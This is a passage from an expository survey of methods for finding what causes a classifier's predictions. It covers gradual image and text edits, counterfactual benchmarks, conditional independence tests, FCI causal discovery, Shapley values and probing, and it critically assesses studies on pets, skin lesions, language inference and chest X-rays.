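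Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, measured such effects in single photographs. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell young people from old in CelebA, where grey hair is less common among people labelled "young". They used editing software to turn one young person's hair grey, and nearly every network changed its prediction to "old" at some stage of its training. The networks hardly responded to the same edit of a second young person, who wore visible makeup. Penzel and Denzler suspect that the makeup influenced the networks more than the hair did, since makeup is strongly correlated with youth in CelebA, but they did not test this by editing the makeup.

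For their main test, Penzel and Denzler sorted photographs of cats and dogs by fur colour and trained three copies of the same convolutional network: an unbiased one on all the photographs, a "dark-cat" network on dark cats and light dogs only, and a "dark-dog" network on dark dogs and light cats only. The dark-cat network correctly classified 93.9% of test images with the colours it had trained on, but only 45.8% of images with the colours reversed. The drop shows that it relied on colour. But a network that used colour alone would have got nearly all the reversed images wrong, so many of the dark-cat network's predictions must have depended on other features. The accuracy figures do not show which ones.

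### What a heat map leaves open

Heat maps are a common way to explain how a network classified a particular image. They colour each part of the image by how much it contributed to the output. Some methods calculate this contribution from the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, and others cover parts of the image and rerun the network. Penzel and Denzler applied six of these methods to a photograph of a light-furred dog. For one method, they moved a grey square of 9 × 9 pixels across the image and recorded how much the "cat" output changed at each position. In many of the maps, the dog's head was the most important region.

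That may well be correct, but it doesn't show which feature of the head caused the prediction, because the grey square hides the head's shape, ears, texture and colour all at once. A network that recognises dogs by their ears could therefore have the same map as one that uses fur colour. The researchers also used LIME, a popular method that hides patches of the image in many combinations. Its maps lined up with fur colour for the biased networks, but did not clearly distinguish these networks from the unbiased one.

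The maps became easier to interpret when the researchers made a second set for a copy of the photograph with black fur. For the biased networks, the head now counted towards the opposite class. But the information about colour came from the edit, and anyone with the edited image can run the network on it without making maps.

### Edits of increasing strength

Penzel and Denzler do this by degrees. Their editor is a diffusion model that follows written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black". At each step, it makes one estimate of the noise in the picture with the instruction, e(z, c), and one without it, e(z, ∅), and combines them as

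e(z, ∅) + s·(e(z, c) − e(z, ∅)),

where z is the unfinished picture, c is the instruction and s is the guidance scale. With s = 0 the instruction has no effect, with s = 1 the editor uses the instructed estimate, and larger values push the picture further in the same direction. A second scale, which they kept fixed, holds the picture close to the original. For the light-furred dog, they raised s from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which makes 92 pictures with increasingly dark fur.

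They then run the classifier on every picture. If F(Iₓ) is the output for the picture with edit strength x, and n is the number of pictures, their score is

E[|∇F|] = (1/n) Σ |∇ₓF(Iₓ)|,

which they call the expected property gradient magnitude. The gradient at each picture is approximately half the difference between the outputs for the next picture and the previous one. (At either end, it is the full difference from the only neighbour.) A score of 0.01 means that the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two pictures, the score is |F(I₁) − F(I₀)|, the absolute effect of the concept on that one image.

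The pictures in between matter when the effect changes direction. For example, as hair goes from brown to grey to white, an age classifier might switch to "old" and then back to "young", because some young people bleach their hair. Suppose its outputs for "old" in five pictures are 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Comparing only the first and last pictures gives an effect of zero, but the absolute gradients are 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.4 and 0.4, so the score is 0.32.

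Random fluctuations in the output can also produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler add a permutation test. They shuffle the outputs among the edit strengths 10,000 times and recalculate the score each time. The response is significant if fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a score as extreme as the real one. A smooth response usually has a much lower score than its shuffled versions. For example, an output that is 0 for the first 46 pictures and 1 for the other 46 has a score of 0.011, but after shuffling its score is about 0.25. Other patterns can have an unusually high score, so the test counts both extremes. The test detects whether the output follows the strength of the edit, even if the output changes only slightly, but it does not identify which change in the pictures was responsible.

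### What the score shows about fur colour

For the light-furred dog, darkening the fur and changing the brightness of the background gave the following scores. All six responses were significant.

| Network | Score for fur colour | Score for background | Did the fur edit change the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark-cat | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | Yes |
| Dark-dog | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | Yes |

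The background had little effect on any of the networks, although tests based only on correlations had suggested otherwise. Penzel and Denzler used three statistical tests of whether the predictions depended on a property after accounting for the label. The tests often disagreed, but by majority vote both biased networks used the background. That may be true across the test set, but the background did not decide the prediction for this dog.

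The fur-colour scores are harder to interpret. Only the biased networks changed their predictions, yet the unbiased network's score is 90% as large as theirs. This is partly because the score adds up the output's movement in both directions. If it covers all 92 pictures, an output that rises from 0 to 1 without falling has a score of about 1/92, or 0.0109, almost exactly what the biased networks scored. The unbiased network's score corresponds to a total movement of about 0.9, but its probability for "cat" never passed 0.5, so it must have gone up and down. The curve of outputs is therefore needed to tell whether the output ended far from where it began, which way it moved and whether the prediction changed.

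Averages over many images separated the networks more clearly. When Penzel and Denzler lightened the fur of all the dark cats in the test set, the average score was 0.0015 for the unbiased network, 0.0047 for the dark-cat network and 0.0031 for the dark-dog network. The biased networks also scored at least twice as high as the unbiased one for the other combinations of animal and colour. Scores for individual images are less comparable, because equal steps in guidance scale don't change the fur's darkness equally. At the same setting, the editor may have turned one dog black and barely changed another.

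The researchers also tested whether the score or heat maps better predicted if an edit would change the network's prediction. For the heat maps, they measured how much the map changed after the edit. The score was right for 84.3% of images with the dark-cat network and 82.2% with the dark-dog network, while no heat-map method exceeded 68%. For the unbiased network, the score reached 86.1% and all six heat-map methods reached about 85%. The comparison favours the score because it is calculated from the same outputs that determine whether the prediction changes. The results are therefore better evidence that heat maps are a poor substitute for running the network on an edited image than that the score adds much to the network's outputs.

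### When the editor changes something else

The main objection to generated edits is that the editor may change more than the instruction specifies. Because some features usually occur together in its training pictures, an editor told to turn someone's hair grey might also add wrinkles, and the prediction of an age classifier that ignored hair would still change. The permutation test would not catch this, because the wrinkles would deepen as the hair turned grey. Pearl's point that a joint distribution does not determine the effects of interventions also applies to the editor. It could reproduce its training pictures perfectly and still change features that should stay the same when another feature is edited.

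Penzel and Denzler accept this as a limitation. Their editor learned from artificial pairs of pictures before and after an edit, which should help with common requests, but it sometimes failed on less common ones. When they asked it to change the brightness of the background but not the fur, it changed the animal more than the background in one picture and replaced the animal in another. With the grey hair, strong settings produced artefacts, so Penzel and Denzler stopped at a lower strength.

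One reply is that people can inspect the edits and discard the ones that failed. For ten dark-furred cats whose edits the researchers had checked, the scores were 0.0064 for the unbiased network and 0.0121 and 0.0108 for the biased ones, much higher than the averages over all the dark-furred cats. The researchers take this to mean that failed edits had lowered the averages. Inspection works well for catching a missing edit or a replaced animal, but it is less reliable for faint changes in texture that a person may miss and a network may still detect.

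Another approach is to edit the image without a generator. To change the backgrounds, the researchers used a simple formula that darkened or brightened the pixels near the edges, assuming that the animal was in the middle. They knew exactly what they had changed, but the strongest edits also altered the animal, and even the unbiased network mistook some dogs for cats.

Pasting worked better with images of skin lesions. The ISIC archive, a public collection of skin images, includes photographs from a study in which researchers placed large coloured patches next to children's healthy moles. A classifier can therefore learn to treat a patch as a sign that a mole is healthy. Penzel and Denzler trained four networks on data in which half the healthy moles had a patch, and four on data without patches. They blended patches from other photographs into images of melanoma, a skin cancer, and gradually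 raised the patches' opacity from 0 to 1. The average scores were between 0.0021 and 0.0053 for the networks trained with patches, and 0.0006 or lower for the others. For three of the four networks trained with patches, the average prediction changed from melanoma to healthy mole.

Ordinary accuracy makes this shortcut look much milder. One of the networks trained with patches, a ResNet-18, scored 89.1% on test data with patches and 82.8% on test data without them. But the patches in the test data appear next to healthy moles, so neither figure measures performance on melanomas with patches, where the shortcut would be dangerous. Pasting a patch into a melanoma image tests that case and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The networks trained without patches serve as a control. Their predictions hardly changed on the same edited images, so covering some skin or adding an unnatural edge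 is not enough to explain the changed predictions of the networks trained with patches.

Researchers can also photograph a real change instead of editing an image. Penzel and Denzler put a toy elephant, a toy giraffe and a toy stegosaurus on a turntable and photographed each through a full rotation. They then used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a written description, to compare every photograph with ten descriptions of each animal. CLIP matched each toy to the right animal at every angle, but the strength of the match varied as the toy turned. The stegosaurus matched its descriptions best from the side and worst from the front or back.

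These photographs record changes that really happened, so they don't depend on the accuracy of an image generator. But turning an object also changes which of its parts are visible and how the light falls on them. The giraffe's best match came when its head was side-on to the camera, and the researchers think the head was responsible. If so, orientation affects the output only by changing how the head looks. They would have to cover or edit the head to confirm this.

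### Control edits

If some side effects are unavoidable, researchers can try to measure them. *RATE* (2024) does this for reward models, which score a language model's responses by how good people would find them. To measure the effect of positive sentiment, for example, it has a language model rewrite a positive response to make it negative. The rewrite may also correct the grammar or alter the tone, and such changes are easy to miss. So the language model rewrites the new text to make it positive again. If rewriting changed only the sentiment, this second rewrite should get the same reward as the original. If it doesn't, comparing the rewards of the two rewrites removes the side effects they share.

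For example, suppose a clumsily written positive response has a reward of 1, polished wording adds 0.5 and negative sentiment subtracts 1. The negative rewrite is polished, so its reward is 0.5, and comparing it with the original puts the effect of positive sentiment at only 0.5. The second rewrite is positive and polished, so its reward is 1.5, and comparing it with the first rewrite gives the correct effect of 1. The correction fails if rewriting has a side effect in only one direction, for instance if the language model always makes negative responses longer.

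### Finding text patterns and testing them

All these methods require someone to choose the feature first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that choice for text classifiers. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the second sentence. For each pattern, it writes a line of code that checks whether a text contains it. The method then uses statistical tests to keep only the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. For MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with the same kinds of labels as SNLI, the tests reduced 625 proposed patterns to ten.

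The next stage edits texts to test whether a classifier uses these patterns. GPT-4o rewrites each example to remove the pattern but keep the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model checks the label. For each pair of texts, the effect is

Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text),

where y is the label associated with the pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava count the classifier as relying on the pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

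By this standard, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, relied on six. The table gives five examples. The odds ratio is the odds of the label among texts with the pattern, divided by its odds among the other texts.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Pairs of texts | Average change for BERT (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
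|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is more than 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
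| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The last pattern has the strongest association with a label, and Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure to produce a detectable change as a sign that classifiers don't necessarily rely on strong associations. This result is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion is right. The estimated change for BERT is about as large as the one for negation, and the main difference is that the test had 27 pairs of texts instead of 421. They calculate that this smaller test had only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The fourth pattern is a better example, because RoBERTa's predictions hardly changed on the same 78 pairs that changed BERT's.

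The edits can also change more than the pattern being tested. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that five no longer clearly had the original label, usually because the correct answer had shifted from "follows" or "contradicts" towards "neither". If a tenth of all edits change the label, even a perfect classifier's average probability for the original label could fall by up to 10 points, so some of BERT's apparent reliance may be correct behaviour. Changed labels are unlikely to be the main explanation for the fourth pattern, because they should have affected RoBERTa's predictions as well. When several patterns occur in the same text, the editor removes them together, so Δp is an upper limit on what each contributes.

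The overlap result has some practical support. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT using the confirmed patterns to identify and correct for shortcuts, its accuracy on HANS, a test designed to detect reliance on word overlap, rose from 52.4% to 65.0%.

The result for film reviews was very different. The patterns were mostly words such as "terrible" and "excellent", with odds ratios of about 5, but BERT did not rely on any of the 13 patterns that had enough examples to test. The average change was less than one point. BERT may still use such words, because every edit had to preserve the review's sentiment, so the language model had to express the same opinion in other words. The result shows only that BERT could recognise the opinion without the removed words.

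In CivilComments, by contrast, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 67 points. Whether insults are a shortcut is debatable, since they are part of what makes a comment toxic. *UNMASK* can show that a classifier depends on a pattern, but someone must decide whether it should. The method also misses features that a line of code cannot detect, such as topic and style.

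### Benchmarks of counterfactual texts

Edited texts can also test explanation methods that do not edit anything. In CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues' collection of restaurant reviews, a method's error is the distance between the effect it predicts for a review and the effect of the human edit. The comparison can use the direction of the effects, their size or both. CEBaB has 15,089 texts, including the edits. The workers who wrote the edits often had to change a large part of a review to alter a single aspect.

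Toker and colleagues object that a human edit only approximates what the same customer would have written after a different meal. In LIBERTy, a language model instead writes both versions from a known causal model. The researchers turn off the randomness in its writing because the language model would otherwise often write a completely new story for the second version, and the comparison would mix the effect of the new story with the effect of the concept.

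The two benchmarks rank explanation methods differently. One method has a language model edit the text and then runs the classifier on the result. Another, matching, compares the text with a similar existing one that already has the desired value of the concept. The simple baseline from CEBaB is a form of matching. Earlier researchers had found that model-written edits did better than matching on CEBaB. On LIBERTy they did worse, with an average error of 0.55 compared with 0.34 for the best form of matching. Toker and colleagues also checked whether each method put pairs of effects in the right order. The best form of matching did so 74% of the time and the model-written edits 49%, about the same as guessing.

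Their explanation is that people and language models both edit by changing as little as possible, so edits score well on CEBaB partly because they resemble human edits. This is plausible, but the benchmarks also measure different things. LIBERTy's reference texts include the resulting changes in other concepts, such as an applicant's education after a change of gender. The prompt specified which other concepts could change, but the editor still had to guess how. The reference texts may also be flawed. Human reviewers judged that the two versions differed in only one concept, but each text is more than 300 words long and the language model wrote it from scratch, so the reviewers may have missed differences in wording that a classifier would detect.

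The best form of matching measured how similar texts were using the internal representations of a separate model trained on the same task. Matching avoids the side effects of editing because both texts already exist. But its quality is limited by how close the closest match in the collection is, and any other difference between the two texts can still affect the comparison.

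## Inferring causes of predictions when inputs cannot be edited

Sometimes an analyst cannot test a model on edited inputs. An outside auditor may have a company's images and the model's predictions for them, but no way to run the model on new images. Some features are also hard to edit alone. For example, dermatologists look at how symmetric a skin lesion is, but making a lesion less symmetric in a photograph also changes its area and border. In these cases, the analyst has only a table of each input's annotated features, its true label and the model's prediction.

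Pearl's principle implies that records alone cannot establish causes, so any conclusion about causes needs assumptions about how the records arose. We can safely assume that a prediction cannot cause the contents of the image. Common causes are a harder problem, because they can link a feature to a prediction that the feature doesn't affect.

### Comparing inputs with the same label

Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, build a test on a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if two variables are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or a third variable causes both. They assume that the label Y is the only common cause of a feature X and the prediction Ŷ. Comparing inputs with the same label removes the label's influence, so any dependence that remains must come from the feature's effect on the prediction.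 A feature that the model does not use should therefore satisfy

X ⊥ Ŷ | Y,

which means that X and Ŷ are independent among inputs with the same label.

Suppose that 100 patients have a lung disease and 100 are healthy, and that X-rays show fluid in 80 of the ill patients and 20 of the healthy ones. Model A uses another finding instead of fluid, while Model B uses fluid. Both classify 90% of the patients correctly. The table shows how many patients each model classifies as ill.

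| Patients | Model A, fluid | Model A, no fluid | Model B, fluid | Model B, no fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 78 of 80 (97.5%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Healthy | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| All | 74 of 100 | 26 of 100 | 86 of 100 | 14 of 100 |

Among patients with the same label, fluid makes no difference to Model A's predictions and a large difference to Model B's, so the rows for those patients show that Model B is the one that uses fluid. The bottom row does not show this, because both models classify patients with fluid as ill far more often than other patients.

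The test fails if there is a second common cause. Suppose a third model also ignores fluid and uses another finding, but severe disease makes both fluid and that finding more common. Half of the 100 ill patients have severe disease.

| Ill patients | Classified as ill, fluid | Classified as ill, no fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Mild | 5 of 10 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
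| All ill | 41 of 50 (82%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |

An analyst who knows only that these patients are ill would compare 82% with 58% and wrongly conclude that the model uses fluid. Recording the severity would solve the problem, but most datasets have only a coarse label.

The test can also miss a feature that the model uses. If every ill patient had fluid and no healthy patient did, neither group would have patients both with and without fluid to compare, so the test would find no dependence on fluid even if the model used it.

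### What the test has found

Reimers and colleagues first tried the test on a network whose workings they could check. The network classified noisy pictures as boxes or crosses. Seven small patterns of pixels appear in every box and in no cross, but the network's design let it use only one, which the researchers could identify from its weights. Each of the seven patterns explained more than 97.5% of the variance in the output. Among pictures of the same class, however, only the pattern the network used was still related to the output. This is an ideal case because only random noise varies within a class, and the noise in each pixel is independent of the rest.

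On COCO, a dataset of photographs, Reimers and colleagues found that a classifier's score depended on the object's size for 73 of the 80 kinds of object, on its vertical position for 51 and on its horizontal position for 10. The last number is probably low because the images were randomly flipped from left to right during training. The result for vertical position is harder to interpret, because an object's vertical position often correlates with its surroundings. A kite near the top of a picture is usually in the sky, and one near the bottom may be on the ground among people. A classifier that used the surroundings and ignored position could therefore give the same result.

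The negative results are just as uncertain. Size did not seem to matter for toasters and hairdryers, and the researchers suggest that the classifier may recognise them from context. But each appears in fewer than 75 images, compared with an average of 1,267 images per kind of object, so the test may have had too little data.

Reimers and colleagues also tested a classifier that distinguishes white-crowned from white-throated sparrows, using 120 photographs. The species differ mainly in the yellow patches near their eyes and the white markings on their throats, but they found no sign that the classifier used the size or colour of either. This did not surprise them, because networks often use features that people find hard to interpret. However, the result is only weak evidence that the classifier ignored the markings, because the test compared birds of the same species, whose markings differ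 only slightly. It could hardly detect whether the classifier used the presence of a white throat.

Later work did not reproduce one result about skin lesions. The first paper found that a classifier used a lesion's symmetry to recognise seborrheic keratosis, a benign growth, but did not use it to recognise melanoma. Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, trained models of the same design and tested them on 10,015 images. All nine melanoma models appeared to use symmetry, and none of the six keratosis models did.

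This second study ran three dependence tests and counted a feature as used if at least two of them detected dependence. To check for false alarms, the researchers included four features that should carry little or no information, such as the lesion's angle in the photograph. In the 92 cases this gave across 23 classifier outputs, they counted two in which a classifier seemed to use one of these features, and their table shows a third. Both of the cases they counted involved the image's position in the archive, which carries some information because images from the same source have neighbouring numbers.

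The same tests suggested that 20 of the 23 outputs depended on the patient's age and 22 on coloured patches next to the lesion. Most of the images used to test for dependence on patches came from the study of children's moles, so the patches may also be correlated with children's skin or a particular camera. The pasted patches described in the previous section are better evidence that classifiers can respond to the patches themselves.

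The three tests often disagreed. A linear test found a dependence on the number of distinct structures inside a lesion for 4 of the 23 outputs, and a test that can detect nonlinear relationships found one for 20. Reimers and colleagues think that these structures make a lesion harder to classify without favouring any class.

*Statistical quantification of confounding bias in predictive modelling* (Spisak, 2021) cites a theorem that no test can both keep false alarms at the chosen rate for every distribution and be useful for detecting real dependence. In Spisak's simulations, a popular rank-based test gave too many false alarms even when the data were only slightly non-normal. His own test shuffles the feature among examples in a way that preserves its relationship with the label, then checks whether the predictions match the real feature better than the shuffled one. This test requires a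 good model of how the feature depends on the label, but makes no assumption about how the predictions are distributed.

Spisak also calculated how much data the test needs. With 1,000 examples, the test detected a feature that explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions at least 94% of the time. With 100 examples, the feature had to explain about 12% of the variance for the test to detect it 75–98% of the time. The sparrow study used a different test, but its 120 photographs were probably too few to detect a small effect.

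### Cauliflowers and the calendar

*Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances* (Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a network that predicts from drone photographs whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. The base version was 72.4% accurate. An adjusted version, which reversed predictions that the network's heat maps suggested were unreliable, was 88.1% accurate. The researchers tested eight features on 194 images. Both versions appeared to use the diameter of the cauliflower's head and the brightness of the image, but only the base version appeared to use the recording date. Neither seemed to use the plant's position in the field, its overall diameter or the amount of weeds.

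That result is encouraging because farmers also judge readiness by the size of the head. But the leaves hide the head in the photographs, so the network must be responding to something visible that is related to the head's size, and the test cannot identify what that is.

The date is harder to interpret. The photographs were taken on four days between 23 August and 3 September, while the plants were still growing. A plant that is not ready on 30 August is probably closer to ready than one that is not ready on 23 August. A network that responded only to growth would therefore give higher scores on later dates, even among plants with the same label. Growth plays the same role here as severity does in the invented example.

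Penzel and colleagues conclude that the adjustment reduced the network's bias. They plotted the scores against the date for each label, and the scores rose in both versions, though less steeply in the adjusted one. The versions therefore differ only in degree, and by less than "used" and "not used" suggest. The researchers also point out that these plots do not show how changing the date would affect a prediction.

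### When the records include every input

Comparing inputs with the same label controls for only one common cause. If the records include everything the model receives, an analyst can control for all of them by comparing inputs that differ in only one feature. This could work for the model that predicted subscription renewals, whose inputs are columns in a table. *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (Chen and Bhatia, 2024) proves that a feature is a direct cause of the prediction exactly when the two are still dependent given all the other features. The proof assumes that no hidden variable influences both a feature and the prediction, and that every combination of feature values can occur.

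The main obstacle is the amount of data needed. A hundred features with two values each have 2¹⁰⁰ possible combinations, so almost no two examples will match on 99 of the features. Chen and Bhatia therefore study algorithms that hold smaller sets of features constant, which requires further assumptions. In simulations with 100 variables and 100,000 examples, six such algorithms had average accuracies of 93–97% when the prediction had seven direct causes and 85–90% when it had ten. These figures somewhat overstate the algorithms' accuracy, because whenever an algorithm found too many causes, the researchers used the true number to discard the weakest.

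### Allowing for features that nobody listed

An image classifier's inputs are pixels, but the features people annotate are concepts, and nobody can be sure of having listed every concept that matters. Sani and colleagues explain that an unlisted concept, such as the lighting, is a hidden common cause if it affects both a listed feature and the prediction, even though the output depends only on the image. The true label is also a hidden common cause, because they analyse only the listed features and the predictions.

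They use Fast Causal Inference (FCI), an algorithm that searches for causal structure without assuming that the records contain every common cause. It works in three stages:

1. Connect every pair of variables with an edge.
2. For each pair, look for a set of other variables, possibly empty, that makes the two independent when the set is held constant. If there is one, remove the edge.
3. Use the pattern of missing edges to work out which of the remaining edges can represent a cause, and in which direction.

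The result is a partial ancestral graph, which shows what all the causal graphs that fit these independences have in common. The only background knowledge Sani and colleagues add is that the prediction does not cause any of the features. A feature Z can then be related to the prediction in four ways.

| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Z → Ŷ | Z is a cause of the prediction, possibly through other features |
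| Z ↔ Ŷ | Z is not a cause of the prediction, but they share a hidden common cause |
| Z o→ Ŷ | Z may be a cause of the prediction, and a hidden common cause is also possible |
| No edge | Z has no influence on the prediction except through other listed features |

### The shapes simulation

Sani and colleagues tested the method on artificial images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. A label of 1 made both kinds of bar more likely, and a vertical bar made a horizontal one more likely. Horizontal bars and circles each made a triangle more likely. The researchers trained a network to recognise the shapes and a logistic regression to predict the label from the network's output. The resulting classifier was 77.89% accurate. Its coefficients for circles and triangles were close to zero, and in effect it predicted 1 only when both bars were present.

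They then ran FCI on the circle, the triangle, the vertical bar and the prediction, deliberately leaving out the horizontal bar. The triangle looks important in these data. The probabilities that generated the images imply that the classifier predicts 1 for about 62% of images with a triangle and 22% of those without one. Comparing images with the same label does not remove this difference. Among images labeled 1, the figures are about 83% and 52%, so the test of Reimers and colleagues would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses triangles.

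FCI correctly drew a double-headed edge between the triangle and the prediction. It could do this because circles make triangles more likely, so if triangles influenced the prediction, circles should be correlated with it too. But the classifier predicts 1 for about 36% of images whether or not they contain a circle. Among images with a triangle, it predicts 1 for about 67% of those without a circle and 55% of those with one, because a triangle with no circle is more likely to have come from a horizontal bar, which the classifier does use. FCI infers from this pattern that the triangle is not a cause and that something hidden connects it to the prediction.

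The vertical bar is a cause, but FCI identified it only as a possible cause, which is correct and less informative. The result for the triangle also depended on a convenient choice of features, because without the circle, FCI could have identified the triangle only as a possible cause. The double-headed edge does not identify the horizontal bar as the missing feature. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) makes the general point that a method can detect confounding without identifying the confounder.

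### Birds and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues also applied FCI to two networks trained on real images. For the first, they sorted 3,538 photographs of birds into nine groups, such as gulls, sparrows and woodpeckers. The network classified 86.57% of the test images correctly. They condensed 312 annotated attributes into 26 features and ran FCI on 50 resamples of the data, each drawn at random with replacement. FCI most often identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes.

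The second network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The dataset had 240 images, half from patients with pneumonia, and the network's test accuracy was 74.55%. The features were seven findings that software had extracted from the radiologists' written reports. Across 100 resamples, the most stable causes or possible causes were infiltration (abnormal material in the lung), atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung). Masses and nodules did not appear to affect the network's predictions.

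Neither study has a known answer to check its results against. Sani and colleagues find the results reassuring because experts consider these features relevant, but a network may ignore relevant features and use others. Resampling shows how much the results vary by chance, but not whether the assumptions are right, because a wrong assumption could produce the same error in every resample.

Another problem is that all the images without pneumonia came from patients whose reports had "no findings", so none of the seven findings occurs in that half of the data. If the network could tell the two groups apart in any way, even by a difference between X-ray machines, its predictions would be correlated with whichever findings were common among the pneumonia patients. FCI allows for such hidden causes, but it would often have to classify these findings as possible causes, and the stability scores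 count possible and definite causes together.

Unlike the two heat-map methods that Sani and colleagues tried, FCI can at least separate features that occupy the same part of an image, such as wing shape and wing pattern.

### A causal Shapley value of zero

Hidden confounding also affects Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among features. To compute them, an analyst fixes the features at their actual values one at a time and records how much the expected output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change from fixing that feature, taken over all possible orders. In the causal version proposed by Janzing and colleagues, the analyst fixes features by intervention, so fixing one does not change the distribution of the others.

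Sani and colleagues give an example in which this value is zero for a feature that affects the prediction. The model's output is

Ŷ = μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂,

and Z₃ influences Z₁. Suppose that μ₀ is 1, that Z₁ and Z₃ have a covariance of 0.6, and that Z₁ happens to have its average value in the input to be explained. If the analyst has already fixed Z₃, then fixing Z₁ at its average leaves the expected output unchanged. If Z₃ can still vary, fixing Z₁ removes the covariance between them, which lowers the average of Z₁Z₃ by 0.6. Each situation applies in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of Z₁ is −0.3. In general, it is −½·μ₀·Cov(Z₁, Z₃) when Z₁ has its average value.

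Now suppose that Z₃ is not on the analyst's list. The calculation treats Z₃ as a constant, z₃, and gives

(z₁ − E[Z₁])·(μ₀z₃ + μ₁),

which is zero when z₁ equals its average, E[Z₁]. The analyst would conclude that Z₁ contributed nothing.

This shows that such an error is possible, but not that it is common. The result is zero for every input only if μ₀z₃ + μ₁ is also zero, so an analyst who calculated values for many inputs would usually discover that Z₁ matters, although the sizes of those values could still be wrong.

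### Testing the assumptions

FCI depends on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the causal graph. Suppose a classifier predicts 1 when exactly one of two features is present, and each feature is present in half the images, independently of the other. Both features cause the prediction, but neither is correlated with it on its own. FCI would remove the edges between the features and the prediction in its first round of tests.

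An exact balance like this is rare, but a near balance is also a problem. If the second feature is present in 55% of images, the classifier predicts 1 for 45% of images with the first feature and 55% of those without it. FCI can detect this difference only with enough data. Ni notes that guarantees for limited data often require that the relevant associations not be too close to zero.

Deterministic ties between features cause a related problem. If two features always occur together, neither varies when the other is held constant, so each seems irrelevant given the other. FCI may then remove both features' edges to the prediction, even if one of them determines it. Sani and colleagues assume that there are no such ties, but some of their bird features are probably close to deterministically related. Sixteen of the 26 are colours, including those of the breast, the belly and the underparts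 as a whole, and the researchers merged similar shades. Wing colour may have seemed unimportant partly because it had little to add once FCI held another colour constant.

The bird data may also have been too sparse. Sani and colleagues allowed FCI to hold up to four features constant at once. Four features with five values each have 625 combinations, so each combination has fewer than six of the 3,538 images on average. With so little data, a test can easily miss a real dependence, causing FCI to remove an edge that should stay. Merging values makes the groups larger but can change the result. *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026) tries to reduce this sensitivity by running FCI on two encodings of the same data and combining the graphs, but it does not test the method on data with a known answer.

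Annotations also have to be accurate. In the invented example with severe and mild disease, holding severity constant removed the misleading association between fluid and the model's predictions. Suppose the records give the wrong severity for a fifth of the patients in each group. Among those recorded as severe, the model would still classify about 88% of patients with fluid as ill and 70% of those without, although it ignores fluid. The X-ray annotations can contain similar errors, because any finding that a radiologist did not mention is recorded as absent. Where no annotations exist, *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models to propose and annotate the features before running FCI. This saves labour, but mistakes in those annotations can also make FCI's results wrong.

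## Intervening on a model's internal representations

An experimenter with access to the model can also intervene between the input and the output. Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The experimenter can pause the network at some layer, change the activations and let the network continue. This avoids editing the input, such as turning a dog's fur black or rewriting a review, but it requires knowing how the activations represent fur colour or negation. Researchers usually try to learn this by probing.

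### What a probe can show

A probe is a second classifier that learns to predict a property z, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations of the model under study. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the standard procedure, in which the model stays fixed and the probe is trained on its activations f_l(x) at layer l. If the probe predicts z well for new inputs, the activations contain information about z. The concept vectors in TCAV come from linear probes.

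Probe accuracy means little without a comparison. A complex probe may memorise which words are nouns, so some researchers also train it on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. Probes can recover a lot of information even from networks with random weights.

A network may also encode information that it doesn't use. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example, a network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k and k, and its output copies the second unit. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, but changing that unit never changes the output.

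Trained image models show the same gap between representing a feature and relying on it. In *Representation Is Not Reliance*, Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026) identified the visual patterns behind a shortcut in one model, then looked for them in another model whose training data lacked the shortcut. The second model still represented the patterns separately from other features, although using them would not have helped it classify its training images.

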